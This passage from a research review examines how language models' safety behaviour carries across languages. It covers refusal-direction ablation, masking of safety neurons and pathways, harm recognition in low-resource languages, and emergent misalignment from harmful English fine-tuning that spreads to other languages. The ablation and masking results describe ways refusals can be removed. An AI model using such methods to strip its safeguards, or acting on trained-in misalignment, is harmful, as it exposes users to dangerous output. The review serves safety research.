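Ivanova also computed directions from the new languages and removed each from the model. Many requests in Bashkir and Tajik already got through, which left little room for an increase, so the study measured the share of remaining refusals that disappeared:

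*share = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)*

The next table shows the results of applying this formula to the study's published rates. A value of 1 means all refusals disappeared, and a negative value means the model refused more than before.

| Direction computed from | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
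| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Belarusian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bashkir | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Tajik | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The English direction works in all four languages, but the Bashkir direction does not work even in Bashkir. Ivanova slightly overstates the result in concluding that directions from Bashkir and Tajik fail to control refusal reliably in any language, since removing the Tajik direction eliminated about 60 percent of the refusals in Belarusian and 30 percent of those in English. The values in the last two columns are also uncertain because the model refused few requests in Bashkir and Tajik before any change, only about 70 and 46 if the study used all 572 requests.

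The method itself may produce weak directions in such languages. Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests that a model showed no inclination to refuse, and Ivanova followed their procedure. In a language where the model refuses one request in ten, few useful examples may be left to average.

The choice of layer also matters. At layer 30, where Ivanova computed the English direction, the Bashkir direction is at right angles to it. The two become more alike at layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction becomes more like the English one earlier, around layers 20 to 25. The model therefore represents something related to refusal in these languages as well as in English, but at different depths. Ivanova did not test whether adding a direction at those layers would work better.

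Ivanova tested one model and used one translation system. The translations were checked manually using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, not native command of the three target languages, and Ivanova is least confident in the Bashkir check.

### Neurons and pathways

A refusal direction describes the model's activity as a whole. Three studies from 2026 examined which individual parts of the network contribute to refusal and whether those parts are the same across languages. Their author lists overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. All three compare activity on harmful and harmless requests in several languages, identify the parts that matter mainly for harmful requests in each language, and check which parts the languages share.

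Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, studied neurons in attention, the part of a model that moves information between words. They scored each neuron by how much the model's output changed when they switched it off. In every layer, they listed the top 3 percent on 802 harmful requests and removed those also in the top 3 percent on 1,000 ordinary ones. A language's shared safety neurons are those on both its own list and the English list.

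*Who Bridges Safety?* instead studied neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer and the connections between them. Two neurons in neighbouring layers form part of a safety pathway if they tend to be active together more on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, or if resetting the first to its usual level on ordinary requests noticeably changes the second. The shared pathways are again those that a language has in common with English.

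*Safety Kernel* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ranked feed-forward outputs separately in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali, rather than using English as the reference. It ranked them by how much more active they were on harmful requests and kept the top 5,000 in each language. About a fifth of each list in Qwen3 and a quarter in Llama 3.1 appeared in all six. Unrelated lists would be expected to share far less than one output.

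In all three studies, the researchers then masked these parts, replacing their activity with zero or an ordinary average. The table shows how many percentage points masking added to the rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail.

| Study | Model | Random parts | All of a language's safety parts | Shared parts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (attention neurons) | Qwen3 8B | +3 | +33 | +12 |
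| | Llama 3.1 8B | +3 | +36 | +6 |
| *Who Bridges Safety?* (pathways) | Qwen3 8B | +1 | +33 | +35 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | −3 | +17 | +10 |
| Xie and colleagues (feed-forward outputs) | Qwen3 8B | +1 | +60 | +53 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | −2 | +50 | +45 |

Masking random parts had little effect, so the parts on the lists contribute to refusal. The results differ on how much of that contribution is shared between languages. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, masking the shared neurons does about a third as much damage as masking a language's whole list in Qwen3, and a sixth as much in Llama, although they call the two comparable. In *Safety Kernel*, the shared parts account for almost 90 percent of the effect. One possible reason for the difference is that languages share more of the parts used for refusal in the feed-forward layers, where Li and colleagues also found neurons linked to toxic language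 in many languages.

*One Anchor for All* (2026), a study of models that accept images as well as text, found that masking shared neurons made the models much less safe in all 10 languages, while masking neurons specific to one language changed little.

Xie and colleagues also ran a test similar to adding a refusal direction. They averaged the activity of the shared parts while a model refused in English and Chinese, then added that average while it answered in other languages. Unsafe answers fell from 20 to 12 percent in Qwen3, from 36 to 31 percent in Llama and from 5 to 3 percent in Gemma 2. These drops are modest, so the parts whose removal damages refusal may not be enough to produce refusal.

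*Who Bridges Safety?* also reports that languages that share more safety pathways with English refuse more reliably and lose more refusals when these shared pathways are masked, as the shared-representation explanation predicts. But languages with more safety pathways of any kind were also safer, and a language with more pathways would share more of them with English anyway. The overlap may therefore reflect how many safety pathways a language has more than how similar they are to those for English.

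The best evidence for a link to pretraining comes from how similarly the shared pathways respond to harm in English and in other languages. This similarity was positive in all nine languages tested and generally stronger in those with more pretraining coverage. Nepali had one of the weaker similarities. The study did not count the pretraining text in each language, so this pattern is rough.

Common pathways don't guarantee that English safety training will carry over. *Who Bridges Safety?* explains why with a short calculation. Let *g* be the gradient of the safety loss on the shared pathways, meaning the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. If training gives weight *c* to examples in another language, a small step of size η changes that language's loss by about

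*−η (g_English · g_other + c |g_other|²)*

The second term always reduces the loss, but it is zero when all the examples are in English. The result then depends on the sign of *g_English · g_other*. If it is negative, training in English makes the model less safe in the other language, even though both languages use the same pathways.

Both outcomes occurred when the researchers updated only the English safety pathways using English examples. The share of unsafe answers on MultiJail across several languages fell from 12.3 to 3.9 percent in Gemma 2 but rose from 15.2 to 23.4 percent in Qwen3. Adding examples in other languages lowered the share to 2.3 percent in Gemma 2 and 8.3 percent in Qwen3. The calculation is an approximation for small steps, so it may not explain the increase in Qwen3.

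Training in several languages did help languages left out of the training data. The researchers held out five languages one at a time, and Gemma 2's average unsafe rate on MultiJail in the held-out languages fell from 10.1 to 3.9 percent. Related languages in the training data may have helped, as in the study by Neuwinger and colleagues.

Choosing shared neurons seems to matter less than the name *Safety Kernel* suggests. Llama's unsafe rate was 5.3 percent when Xie and colleagues trained only the shared neurons, and 6.8 percent when they trained an equally large set chosen from English alone. Unrestricted training brought the rate down to 4.7 percent but hurt the model's mathematics more.

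The absolute rates also need some caution. *Who Transfers Safety?* reports that the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 73 percent of the Bengali AdvBench requests, while *Who Bridges Safety?* reports 40 percent for the same model and test. Both papers used GPT-4o as the judge.

### Safety activity tied to a language

Other evidence suggests that the shared machinery is partly tied to the language of the request. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activity into a few directions drawn from a very large set. These directions, called features, are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Using the same questions in eight languages, the researchers identified the features in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 that best predicted harmful answers, harmless answers and the language of the prompt.

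Features linked to harmful answers were strongest in the late layers. In Llama and Qwen2.5, their similarity to the features that identify the language also peaked in these layers. The average similarity was about 0.3 in those two models and roughly 0.1 in Gemma, where 1 means identical directions.

The difference had practical effects. When the researchers suppressed the Hindi features linked to harm, all three models gave harmful answers less often, but Llama and Qwen2.5 often stopped writing in Hindi, while Gemma kept writing in it. When they replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones, the share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points for Qwen2.5, 5 points for Gemma and almost zero for Llama.

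Gemma also had the most even refusal rates in the PolyRefuse tests. A model that keeps safety apart from language might refuse more consistently, but three models are too few to establish this. Upadhyaya and Sikdar say they can't tell whether the difference comes from pretraining data, safety training or model design.

They also found that English safety features were the least similar to those of other languages, which seems to contradict the success of the English refusal direction. The two results may apply to different layers. In Llama and Gemma, languages shared safety features most in the middle layers, and English differed mainly in the late ones. Llama's refusal directions were most similar across languages around layer 12 of 32, close to the layer that Yang and colleagues chose for *LASA*. A direction averaged over many requests may also capture a shared component that the five strongest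 features in each language miss.

### What "universal" can mean

Wang and colleagues limited their claim to safety-aligned languages, where it holds up well. If a model already refuses reliably in two languages, the refusal direction computed from one will usually control refusal in the other. Ivanova found only one-way transfer with Bashkir and Tajik. The English direction still had a clear effect in both languages, but directions computed from them were weak or useless.

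A model can have a refusal direction that works across languages and still refuse less reliably in some of them. For the model to refuse, a harmful request has to produce activity along the direction, and that activity has to lead to a refusal. Experiments that add the direction test the second step, which seems to work at least partly even in languages where the model almost never refuses. Refusal appears to break down at the first step, but other experiments are needed to determine whether the model fails to detect the harm or detects it without refusing.

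This favours the shared-representation explanation over the idea that each language has its own safety training and mechanism. It is weaker evidence about generalized values, because PolyRefuse is a translated test, and a narrow rule could produce the same results on such tests as a broad aversion to harm. A more informative test would compute the direction from translated requests, then measure how strongly it activates on requests involving harms with no English counterpart, in a language the model demonstrably understands.

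## Recognising harm without refusing it

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba, the answer alone does not show whether the model missed the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Two studies examined models' internal activity to find out, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that models still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in languages where they seldom refuse. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful requests in four African languages produce almost none of the activity linked to harm in English.

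### A harm score for 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and sorted them by Common Crawl share into ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages. They gave the requests to three models and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer was a refusal. The table shows refusal rates in percent.

| Languages | Qwen2.5 7B: harmful | Qwen2.5 7B: harmless | Gemma 2 9B: harmful | Gemma 2 9B: harmless | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless |
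|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource average | 85.6 | 0.9 | 94.5 | 1.7 | 83.5 | 0.6 |
| Medium-resource average | 74.4 | 2.5 | 92.5 | 1.6 | 69.8 | 1.1 |
| Low-resource average | 28.8 | 13.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Swahili | 22.9 | 9.0 | 86.2 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 5.4 | 72.7 | 14.4 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Burmese | 29.5 | 8.4 | 54.9 | 3.8 | 40.2 | 8.0 |
| Khmer | 31.1 | 7.0 | 74.3 | 5.4 | 44.8 | 5.2 |
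| Sinhala | 41.4 | 11.6 | 67.0 | 5.8 | 40.9 | 4.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 | 39.8 | 66.6 | 30.4 | 20.8 | 9.8 |

On average, the three models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in medium-resource languages and 43.9 percent in low-resource languages. They refused an average of about 10 percent of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. The model mattered as much as the language, as Gemma refused 86 percent of the harmful Swahili requests and Qwen2.5 refused 23 percent.

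The researchers then computed a direction *v* in the same way as a refusal direction. They pooled the ten high-resource languages and used no low-resource data. Each request's harm score is

*s = h · v*

where *h* is the model's activity at the end of the prompt, in a middle layer. They chose the layer where removing *v* reduced refusal most. Removal almost eliminated refusal of harmful high-resource requests in Qwen2.5 and cut it below 15 percent in the other two models, so *v* does more than correlate with refusal.

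They measured how well the score separates harmful requests from harmless ones by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages and well above chance in the rest. In several languages, the AUC was high but the refusal rate was low.

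This is compatible with the poor separation that Ivanova found in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova's score measures how well requests separate across all of a model's activity at a layer, while the AUC measures how well they separate along a single direction. Two groups of requests can overlap in most directions and still differ consistently in one.

### How a shift in scores lowers refusal

Aziz and colleagues also found that harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average. Lower scores can reduce refusal while leaving the AUC high. For example, suppose harm scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the model refuses any request that scores above 6.

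| Language | Average score, harmful | Average score, harmless | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 2 | 97.7 | 2.3 | 0.998 |
| Language A | 6 | −2 | 50 | under 0.01 | 0.998 |
| Language B | 6 | 5 | 50 | 31 | 0.64 |

With bell curves of equal width, the AUC depends only on the distance between the averages:

*AUC = Φ( (harmful average − harmless average) / (2 × √2) )*

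where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. In English and in language A the distance is 8, so *z* is 2.83 and the AUC is 0.998. In language B the distance is 1, so *z* is 0.35 and the AUC is 0.64.

The model refuses half of the harmful requests in both A and B, but only A is easy to repair. Lowering the threshold from 6 to 2 in A restores the English rates exactly. The same change in B would also make the model refuse 97.7 percent of harmful requests, but it would then refuse 93 percent of harmless ones too. In the toy model from the first section, translation into A shifts every request by the same amount against the direction *w*. Translation into B also brings harmful and harmless requests closer together.

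Real languages probably fall between A and B. Aziz and colleagues describe the drop mainly for harmful requests. If the harmful average fell to 6 while the harmless average stayed at 2, the AUC would be 0.92. A threshold of 4 would be the best compromise, refusing 84 percent of harmful requests and 16 percent of harmless ones.

### Resetting the threshold

If low-resource languages resemble A, a few labelled examples should be enough to find a better threshold. Aziz and colleagues tested this with a classifier separate from the model's own refusals. Using one or two harmful requests in the target language, and an equal number of harmless ones, often made the classifier noticeably more accurate. Keeping the high-resource direction and moving only the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction from so few examples.

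They then used a classifier with ten directions instead of one to control the model, adding *v* to the model's activity when the classifier flagged a request as harmful and removing *v* otherwise. The next table gives the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages. Of the harmful requests that the model still did not refuse in the final version, the last column gives the share that the classifier had correctly flagged.

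| Model | Unmodified | Classifier trained on high-resource data only | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless local examples | Remaining failures that the classifier had flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 | 50 |

With the local examples, the refusal rate across the three models rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent on harmful prompts and from 9.9 to 12.7 percent on harmless ones.

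Gemma behaves most like language A. It improved without any local data, and nearly all its remaining failures were requests the classifier missed. Llama needed the local examples because a threshold set on high-resource languages made it less selective than the unmodified model.

Qwen2.5's failures mostly came after the classifier had flagged a request. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84 percent of the harmful requests and the system added *v* to each, yet the model refused only 32 percent. Lowering the threshold would do little for requests that were already flagged. *LASA* also found that harm was readable in Qwen2.5's Swahili activity but did not lead to refusal.

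### Signs that a shift is only part of the gap

Refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1 percent in the high-resource languages to about 10 percent in the low-resource ones. A downward shift alone should make these refusals rarer, as it does in language A.

The refusal rates allow a rough check on how much a shift in the harm score can explain. If a model refuses whenever its harm score passes a threshold, and the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, the refusal rates for the two groups determine the AUC. Llama's Swahili rates, 38.6 and 0.8 percent, imply an AUC of 0.93, which a shifted score could easily produce. Qwen2.5's rates imply an AUC of 0.66 in Swahili and 0.47 in Amharic, where 0.47 means no separation. If the score inside Qwen2.5 separates requests much better than that, its refusals do not reflect most of the available information,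 and moving the threshold cannot fully fix the problem.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) makes a similar comparison for reworded requests in 15 models. It sets an internal harm monitor to flag the same number of harmless requests as the model refuses, then counts how many harmful requests the monitor catches. The monitors caught no more harmful requests than the models refused. Aziz and colleagues did not compare the score with refusals in this way.

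Errors in judging the answers may explain some of the mismatch. In an audit of 600 low-resource answers, GPT-4o mini labelled about 7 percent of non-refusals as refusals, which could account for much of the refusal of harmless requests in the table. It was also told to count garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so an unknown share of the 56 percent of harmful low-resource requests that the models did not refuse received useless answers.

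In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had models fetch a web page and answer a harmful request in a required language. They audited non-harmful answers from four small models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi, and classed only 40 percent as genuine refusals. Another 52 percent cited difficulty with the language or were unusable.

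Aziz and colleagues' results raise doubts about how well the models understood the low-resource languages. On a translated exam with four choices per question, where guessing would score 25 percent, the unmodified models scored between 23 and 35 percent in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. Yet Gemma, which scored 23 percent in Amharic, refused 73 percent of the harmful Amharic requests. Either the exam score understates how well Gemma understands Amharic, or a model needs very little Amharic to recognise the blatant harms in PolyRefuse.

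### Literal and localized requests in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues wanted to know whether English safety training carries over to requests phrased as speakers of other languages would phrase them. They built the LoDNA dataset from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a responsible model should not simply answer. They used Google Translate to translate the questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the results to make a literal version, then rewrote each question in more natural, local wording with the same harmful intent.

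For each model and language, the researchers computed an English harm direction *r* and the corresponding difference in average activity, *d*, in the African language. They then calculated how much of the English direction *d* recovers:

*retained signal = (r · d) / (r · r)*

In the made-up example above, where activity matters only through the harm score, language A retains 100 percent and language B retains 12.5 percent (a distance of 1 compared with 8). The table gives the layer 16 results for the literal version, followed by the localized one.

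| Language | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than a tenth of the English signal. Localizing the wording usually lowered this share, by about three points at most, so most of the loss already appeared in the literal translations. The localized questions keep the intent of an English original, so they do not test harms that have no English counterpart.

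Oppong and colleagues suggest that models understand these requests but fail to connect them to their safety mechanisms. Their evidence for understanding is weak. They cite a Swahili answer from Mistral as proof that the model understood the request, but they note beside it that Mistral failed to understand the literal version and had limited understanding of the localized one. Native speakers who read the models' answers found repetition, invented words and replies in the wrong language. Qwen2.5 mistook one Twi question for Wolof and answered in French.

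The study also estimated how likely the models were to begin a response with a standard refusal phrase, which averaged about 1 percent. It is hard to judge how low that is without the same estimate for English or a list that covers other ways of declining.

### Why the two studies disagree

Different languages or models cannot be the main reason the studies' results differ, because both tested Swahili and Amharic on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They also read Qwen2.5 at neighbouring layers, 15 and 16. Their results agree on one point, Swahili on Llama. Oppong and colleagues found the strongest link to English there, and Aziz and colleagues found the most refusals there among the four language-model combinations the studies share.

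The AUC depends on the distance between the two groups relative to the spread of scores within them. Retained signal is that distance as a share of the English distance, regardless of spread. A language whose scores all lie close together could therefore have a high AUC and a low retained signal. In the made-up example, though, a retained signal of 10 percent would imply an AUC of only about 0.6 if the spread were the same as in English.

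The choice of harmless requests probably matters more, and it biases the two studies in opposite directions. Oppong and colleagues took their safe English prompts from one dataset, their safe Hausa and Swahili prompts from another, and their safe Twi text from a collection of parallel sentences. The difference *d* therefore mixes harm with whatever else distinguishes the datasets, such as topic and style, which can hide a shared harm signal. The same flaw inflates the similarity between literal and localized questions, which the researchers report as 0.95 or higher, because both differences subtract the same safe average.

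Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same requests in every language, which avoids that problem but creates another. Their harmful requests come mostly from AdvBench, and their harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Any difference between these sources will survive translation, so a score can separate them in Amharic without detecting harm itself. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests this weakness by fitting harm scores to AdvBench and Alpaca requests, then applying them to pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that the AUC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69.

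Balani and Panda trained a classifier on a model's activity for English requests and applied it unchanged to nine other languages. In the easy version, it separated harmful requests in AdvBench from harmless ones in Alpaca. In the hard version, it had to separate the two halves of XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones in similar wording. The paper at one point describes both halves as safe, which must be a slip. The table gives the AUC for seven of the ten languages.

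| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, easy | Qwen2.5 7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

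The easy columns reproduce Aziz and colleagues' result. In the hard columns, Amharic is close to chance, although the same classifier was nearly perfect in English and French. Balani and Panda conclude that the models' recognition of harm weakens in low-resource languages, and that because a corrected threshold can recover refusals even from a weak signal, the recovered refusals don't show that the signal is intact.

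Translation may account for part of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the requests with a small version of Meta's translation system, and a safe request may differ from its unsafe look-alike by a single word. When they translated the requests back into English, the Telugu ones were about as close to the originals as the Vietnamese ones, although Qwen2.5's drop was ten times larger in Telugu. But they used the same system in both directions, which could hide errors that a Telugu speaker would notice. The models also split Telugu and Amharic words into many more pieces than English ones. After the researchers adjusted for word splitting and translation quality, the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant, though nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

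*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) tested a model with much better command of its languages, Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the main languages of India. The test used harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one. In the middle of the network, the harm directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had a similarity of about 0.9 to the English one. Harmful and harmless requests in these languages were 59 to 67 percent as far apart as in English. Multiplying the similarity by this relative distance gives a retained signal of roughly 53 to 60 percent, far above Oppong and colleagues' figures.

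Sarvam-30B still refused less reliably in the Indian languages. When the researchers added the harm direction at every step of an answer, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4 percent of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same strength produced refusals in about 13 percent. The shared signal was therefore present and could produce refusals, but it was too weak to do so reliably on its own.

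The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that models carry a rough signal of blatant harm into many languages, but in the languages they know least, the signal is weaker and less able to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues' harmless requests were too easy to reveal this decline, and Oppong and colleagues' comparison could not isolate the signal that does carry over.

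### What this means for the explanations

A model can recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it, because it computes harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that internal activity at the end of the user's instruction groups requests by whether they are harmful, while activity at the end of the fixed formatting that follows groups them by whether the model will refuse. When the researchers deleted that formatting, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96 to 59 percent.

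If the direct-coverage explanation is right, models should recognise harm without refusing it in any language where the developer had no safety data. They would learn to recognise harm from pretraining and to refuse it from safety examples in each language. The gain from 64 local examples fits this explanation. It is hard to test in African languages, where Lemofouet and colleagues find that both pretraining text and safety data are scarce.

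The shared-representation explanation needs refining, because a language can be well linked to English in the middle layers, where the model represents meaning, but poorly linked in later ones. In Sarvam-30B, the specialised sub-networks most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all in the last layer. Supporters of the explanation would have to say in advance which layers count, or it could fit any result.

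Recognition without refusal is awkward for the value-generalization explanation, which predicts that a model will act on harm it recognises. But a direction that detects harm may not be the feature the model uses, according to *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026). Aziz and colleagues partly answer this objection, since adding or removing their direction changes refusal. A defender can still say that the model is as averse to harm as before but perceives it dimly, like someone who half-understands a request. Balani and Panda's results make that reply more plausible for Amharic than for Hindi, where harm remains easy to detect but Qwen2.5 refused only 66 percent of the harmful requests in PolyRefuse.

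The strongest evidence against a general value comes from IndoSafety, a test that Aziz and colleagues also ran. Its harmful requests include 1,316 about specifically Indonesian matters, such as regional separatism and local religious sensitivities, written in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. The classifier missed only about 3 percent of these local requests, but on the whole test the unmodified models refused only 6 percent (Qwen2.5), 15 percent (Gemma) and 16 percent (Llama).

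If the classifier's results show that the models recognised harm, then they recognised unfamiliar harms and mostly answered anyway. This is uncertain because the harmless requests in this comparison were again ordinary instructions, not innocent questions about the same Indonesian topics, so the classifier may have detected the topic rather than the harm. The harmful requests are also subtler than those in AdvBench, and Aziz and colleagues give no refusal rate for them in English. If a model would answer most of them in English too, it refuses only a narrow range of requests, and its Indonesian answers would reveal little about the effect of language.

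## Harmful behaviour trained in English and found in other languages

Researchers can train a model to behave harmfully in English and then test for the same behaviour in other languages, as a control for the experiments on refusal. If the harmful behaviour transfers between languages in the same pattern as refusal, a refusal in Korean is only weak evidence that the model has good values.

How weak depends on how often refusal would carry over with no value behind it. Let *V* stand for the claim that a model has a general aversion to harm, and *T* for the observation that its refusals transfer. Bayes' rule gives

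*P(V | T) = P(T | V) P(V) / [ P(T | V) P(V) + P(T | not V) P(not V) ]*

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone gives *V* a 50 percent chance and expects transfer 90 percent of the time if *V* is true. If they expect transfer only 30 percent of the time if *V* is false, observing it raises their confidence in *V* to 75 percent. If experiments with harmful habits persuade them to raise that 30 percent to 80 percent, observing transfer raises their confidence only to 53 percent.

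*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs* (Poppi and colleagues, 2024) found that harmful fine-tuning in one language also weakens a model's refusals in others, an early sign that bad behaviour carries over between languages. Training that gives a model bad behaviour it did not have before is a closer counterpart to safety training than training that weakens its refusals.

### Emergent misalignment

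Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a model develops after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts the best-known case. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a previously well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it then gave dangerous advice and recommended crime in answer to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this.

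The effect also appears in small models, including one with half a billion parameters. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes small models, trained on three new datasets, that gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and coherent answers 99 percent of the time, compared with 6 and 69 percent in earlier work.

The usual test asks a model eight open-ended questions, and a second model scores each answer for alignment and coherence. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts an answer only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data. The last condition is needed because a model trained on risky financial advice will probably give bad answers to a question about making money quickly, which would show only the narrow behaviour it was taught.

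Much of the effect seems to depend on a single direction in the model's activations, as refusal does. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* found that adding such a direction to an ordinary chat model misaligns it, and removing it from a misaligned model restores good behaviour. A direction computed from one fine-tuned model could also be used to remove misalignment from others trained on different datasets.

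The smallest version of this training shows how an English habit could reach another language. *Model Organisms* found that a single rank-1 adapter can be enough. Such an adapter leaves a layer's existing weights, *W*, unchanged and adds one fixed direction, *b*, to the layer's output:

*output = W h + (a · h) b*

Training chooses *a*, which sets how strongly each input triggers the push, and *b*, which sets where the push leads. If translation shifts the activity from *h* to *h + d*, the strength of the push becomes

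*a · h + a · d*

The habit carries over to a new language if *a · d* is small, or at least not strongly negative, and the direction *b* also leads to misaligned text in that language. The condition on *a · d* is the same as for refusal in the first section's toy model, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether *b* leads to harm or to a refusal.

### Tiny Aya in eight languages

*Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a family of small open models from the Canadian AI company Cohere. The models handle more than 70 languages and aim to cover them well despite their small size. These languages appear to share much of the models' internal processing. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* used sparse autoencoders and found that most of the models' features are common to many languages, while a much smaller set is specific to particular languages or scripts.

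In *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Joana da Matta and colleagues in a Cohere research programme fine-tuned Tiny Aya models of 3.35 billion parameters on harmful English text and tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, but to different degrees. The team reports that the network appears to contain a shared misalignment direction, and that transfer was strongest in languages whose internal representations overlap most with that direction. A summary in Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) is a little more cautious, describing evidence that certain directions linked to misalignment "may generalize between languages", with a strength that varied significantly between language pairs.

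All the harmful examples were in English, so direct coverage can't explain the misaligned answers in Yoruba. The shared-representation explanation predicts the uneven spread across languages, and Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for reduced toxicity.

Overlap is only the nearest cause, though. It could itself depend on resource level, script or language family, and the choice of languages offers some ways to tell these apart:

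- Hindi and Urdu are largely the same language in everyday speech, but Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu a form of the Arabic script. A large difference between them would point to script or to the amount of text.
- Hindi and Marathi share a script and a family, but Hindi has far more text online.
- Hausa and Yoruba use the Latin alphabet, as English does, but have little text and are unrelated to English. If script mattered most, transfer to them should be better than to Hindi.

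Script may matter less than the other two. *Minionese* (2026) studied refusal in Llama, Qwen and Aya models and found that only the main refusal direction carries over between languages, while secondary directions are specific to families of scripts. If misalignment also depends mostly on one main direction, script should have only a small effect on it. This is a guess based on results about refusal, and misalignment may work differently.

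How well the model knows each language could also explain the pattern. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained a model on several synthetic tasks, then gave it bad examples in one subject. Misalignment spread to other subjects much more on tasks that the model had learned well. If languages behave like tasks, a model would pick up less misalignment in Hausa than in Portuguese because its Hausa is worse. The correlation with overlap would then reflect how well the model knows each language overall, the same confound that weakens Li and colleagues' result.

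### Reading low rates in weak languages

As in tests of refusal, a model with a poor command of a language can look safer than it is, since only coherent answers count as misaligned. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Aya 101, an older multilingual model, looked 35 percentage points safer in Yoruba than in English, but attributes the gap to the model's very poor comprehension of Yoruba.

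*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may be misaligned in entirely different ways. It measures eight misaligned behaviours separately and compares each fine-tuned model with a matched control trained on harmless data, to avoid mistaking lost ability for bad intent. One model could likewise be misaligned in different ways in two languages. If English training made Tiny Aya hostile in Portuguese and merely careless in Hausa, a single score would not show the difference.

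### How evenly harmful and safe habits spread

A fair comparison would start with two copies of one model. One copy would train on good examples in English and the other on an equal number of bad ones, and the measure for each language would be

*spread = change in that language / change in English*

If the two copies gave similar values across languages, the routes would be the same. Each study described here trained in only one of these directions, so we can compare their results only roughly.

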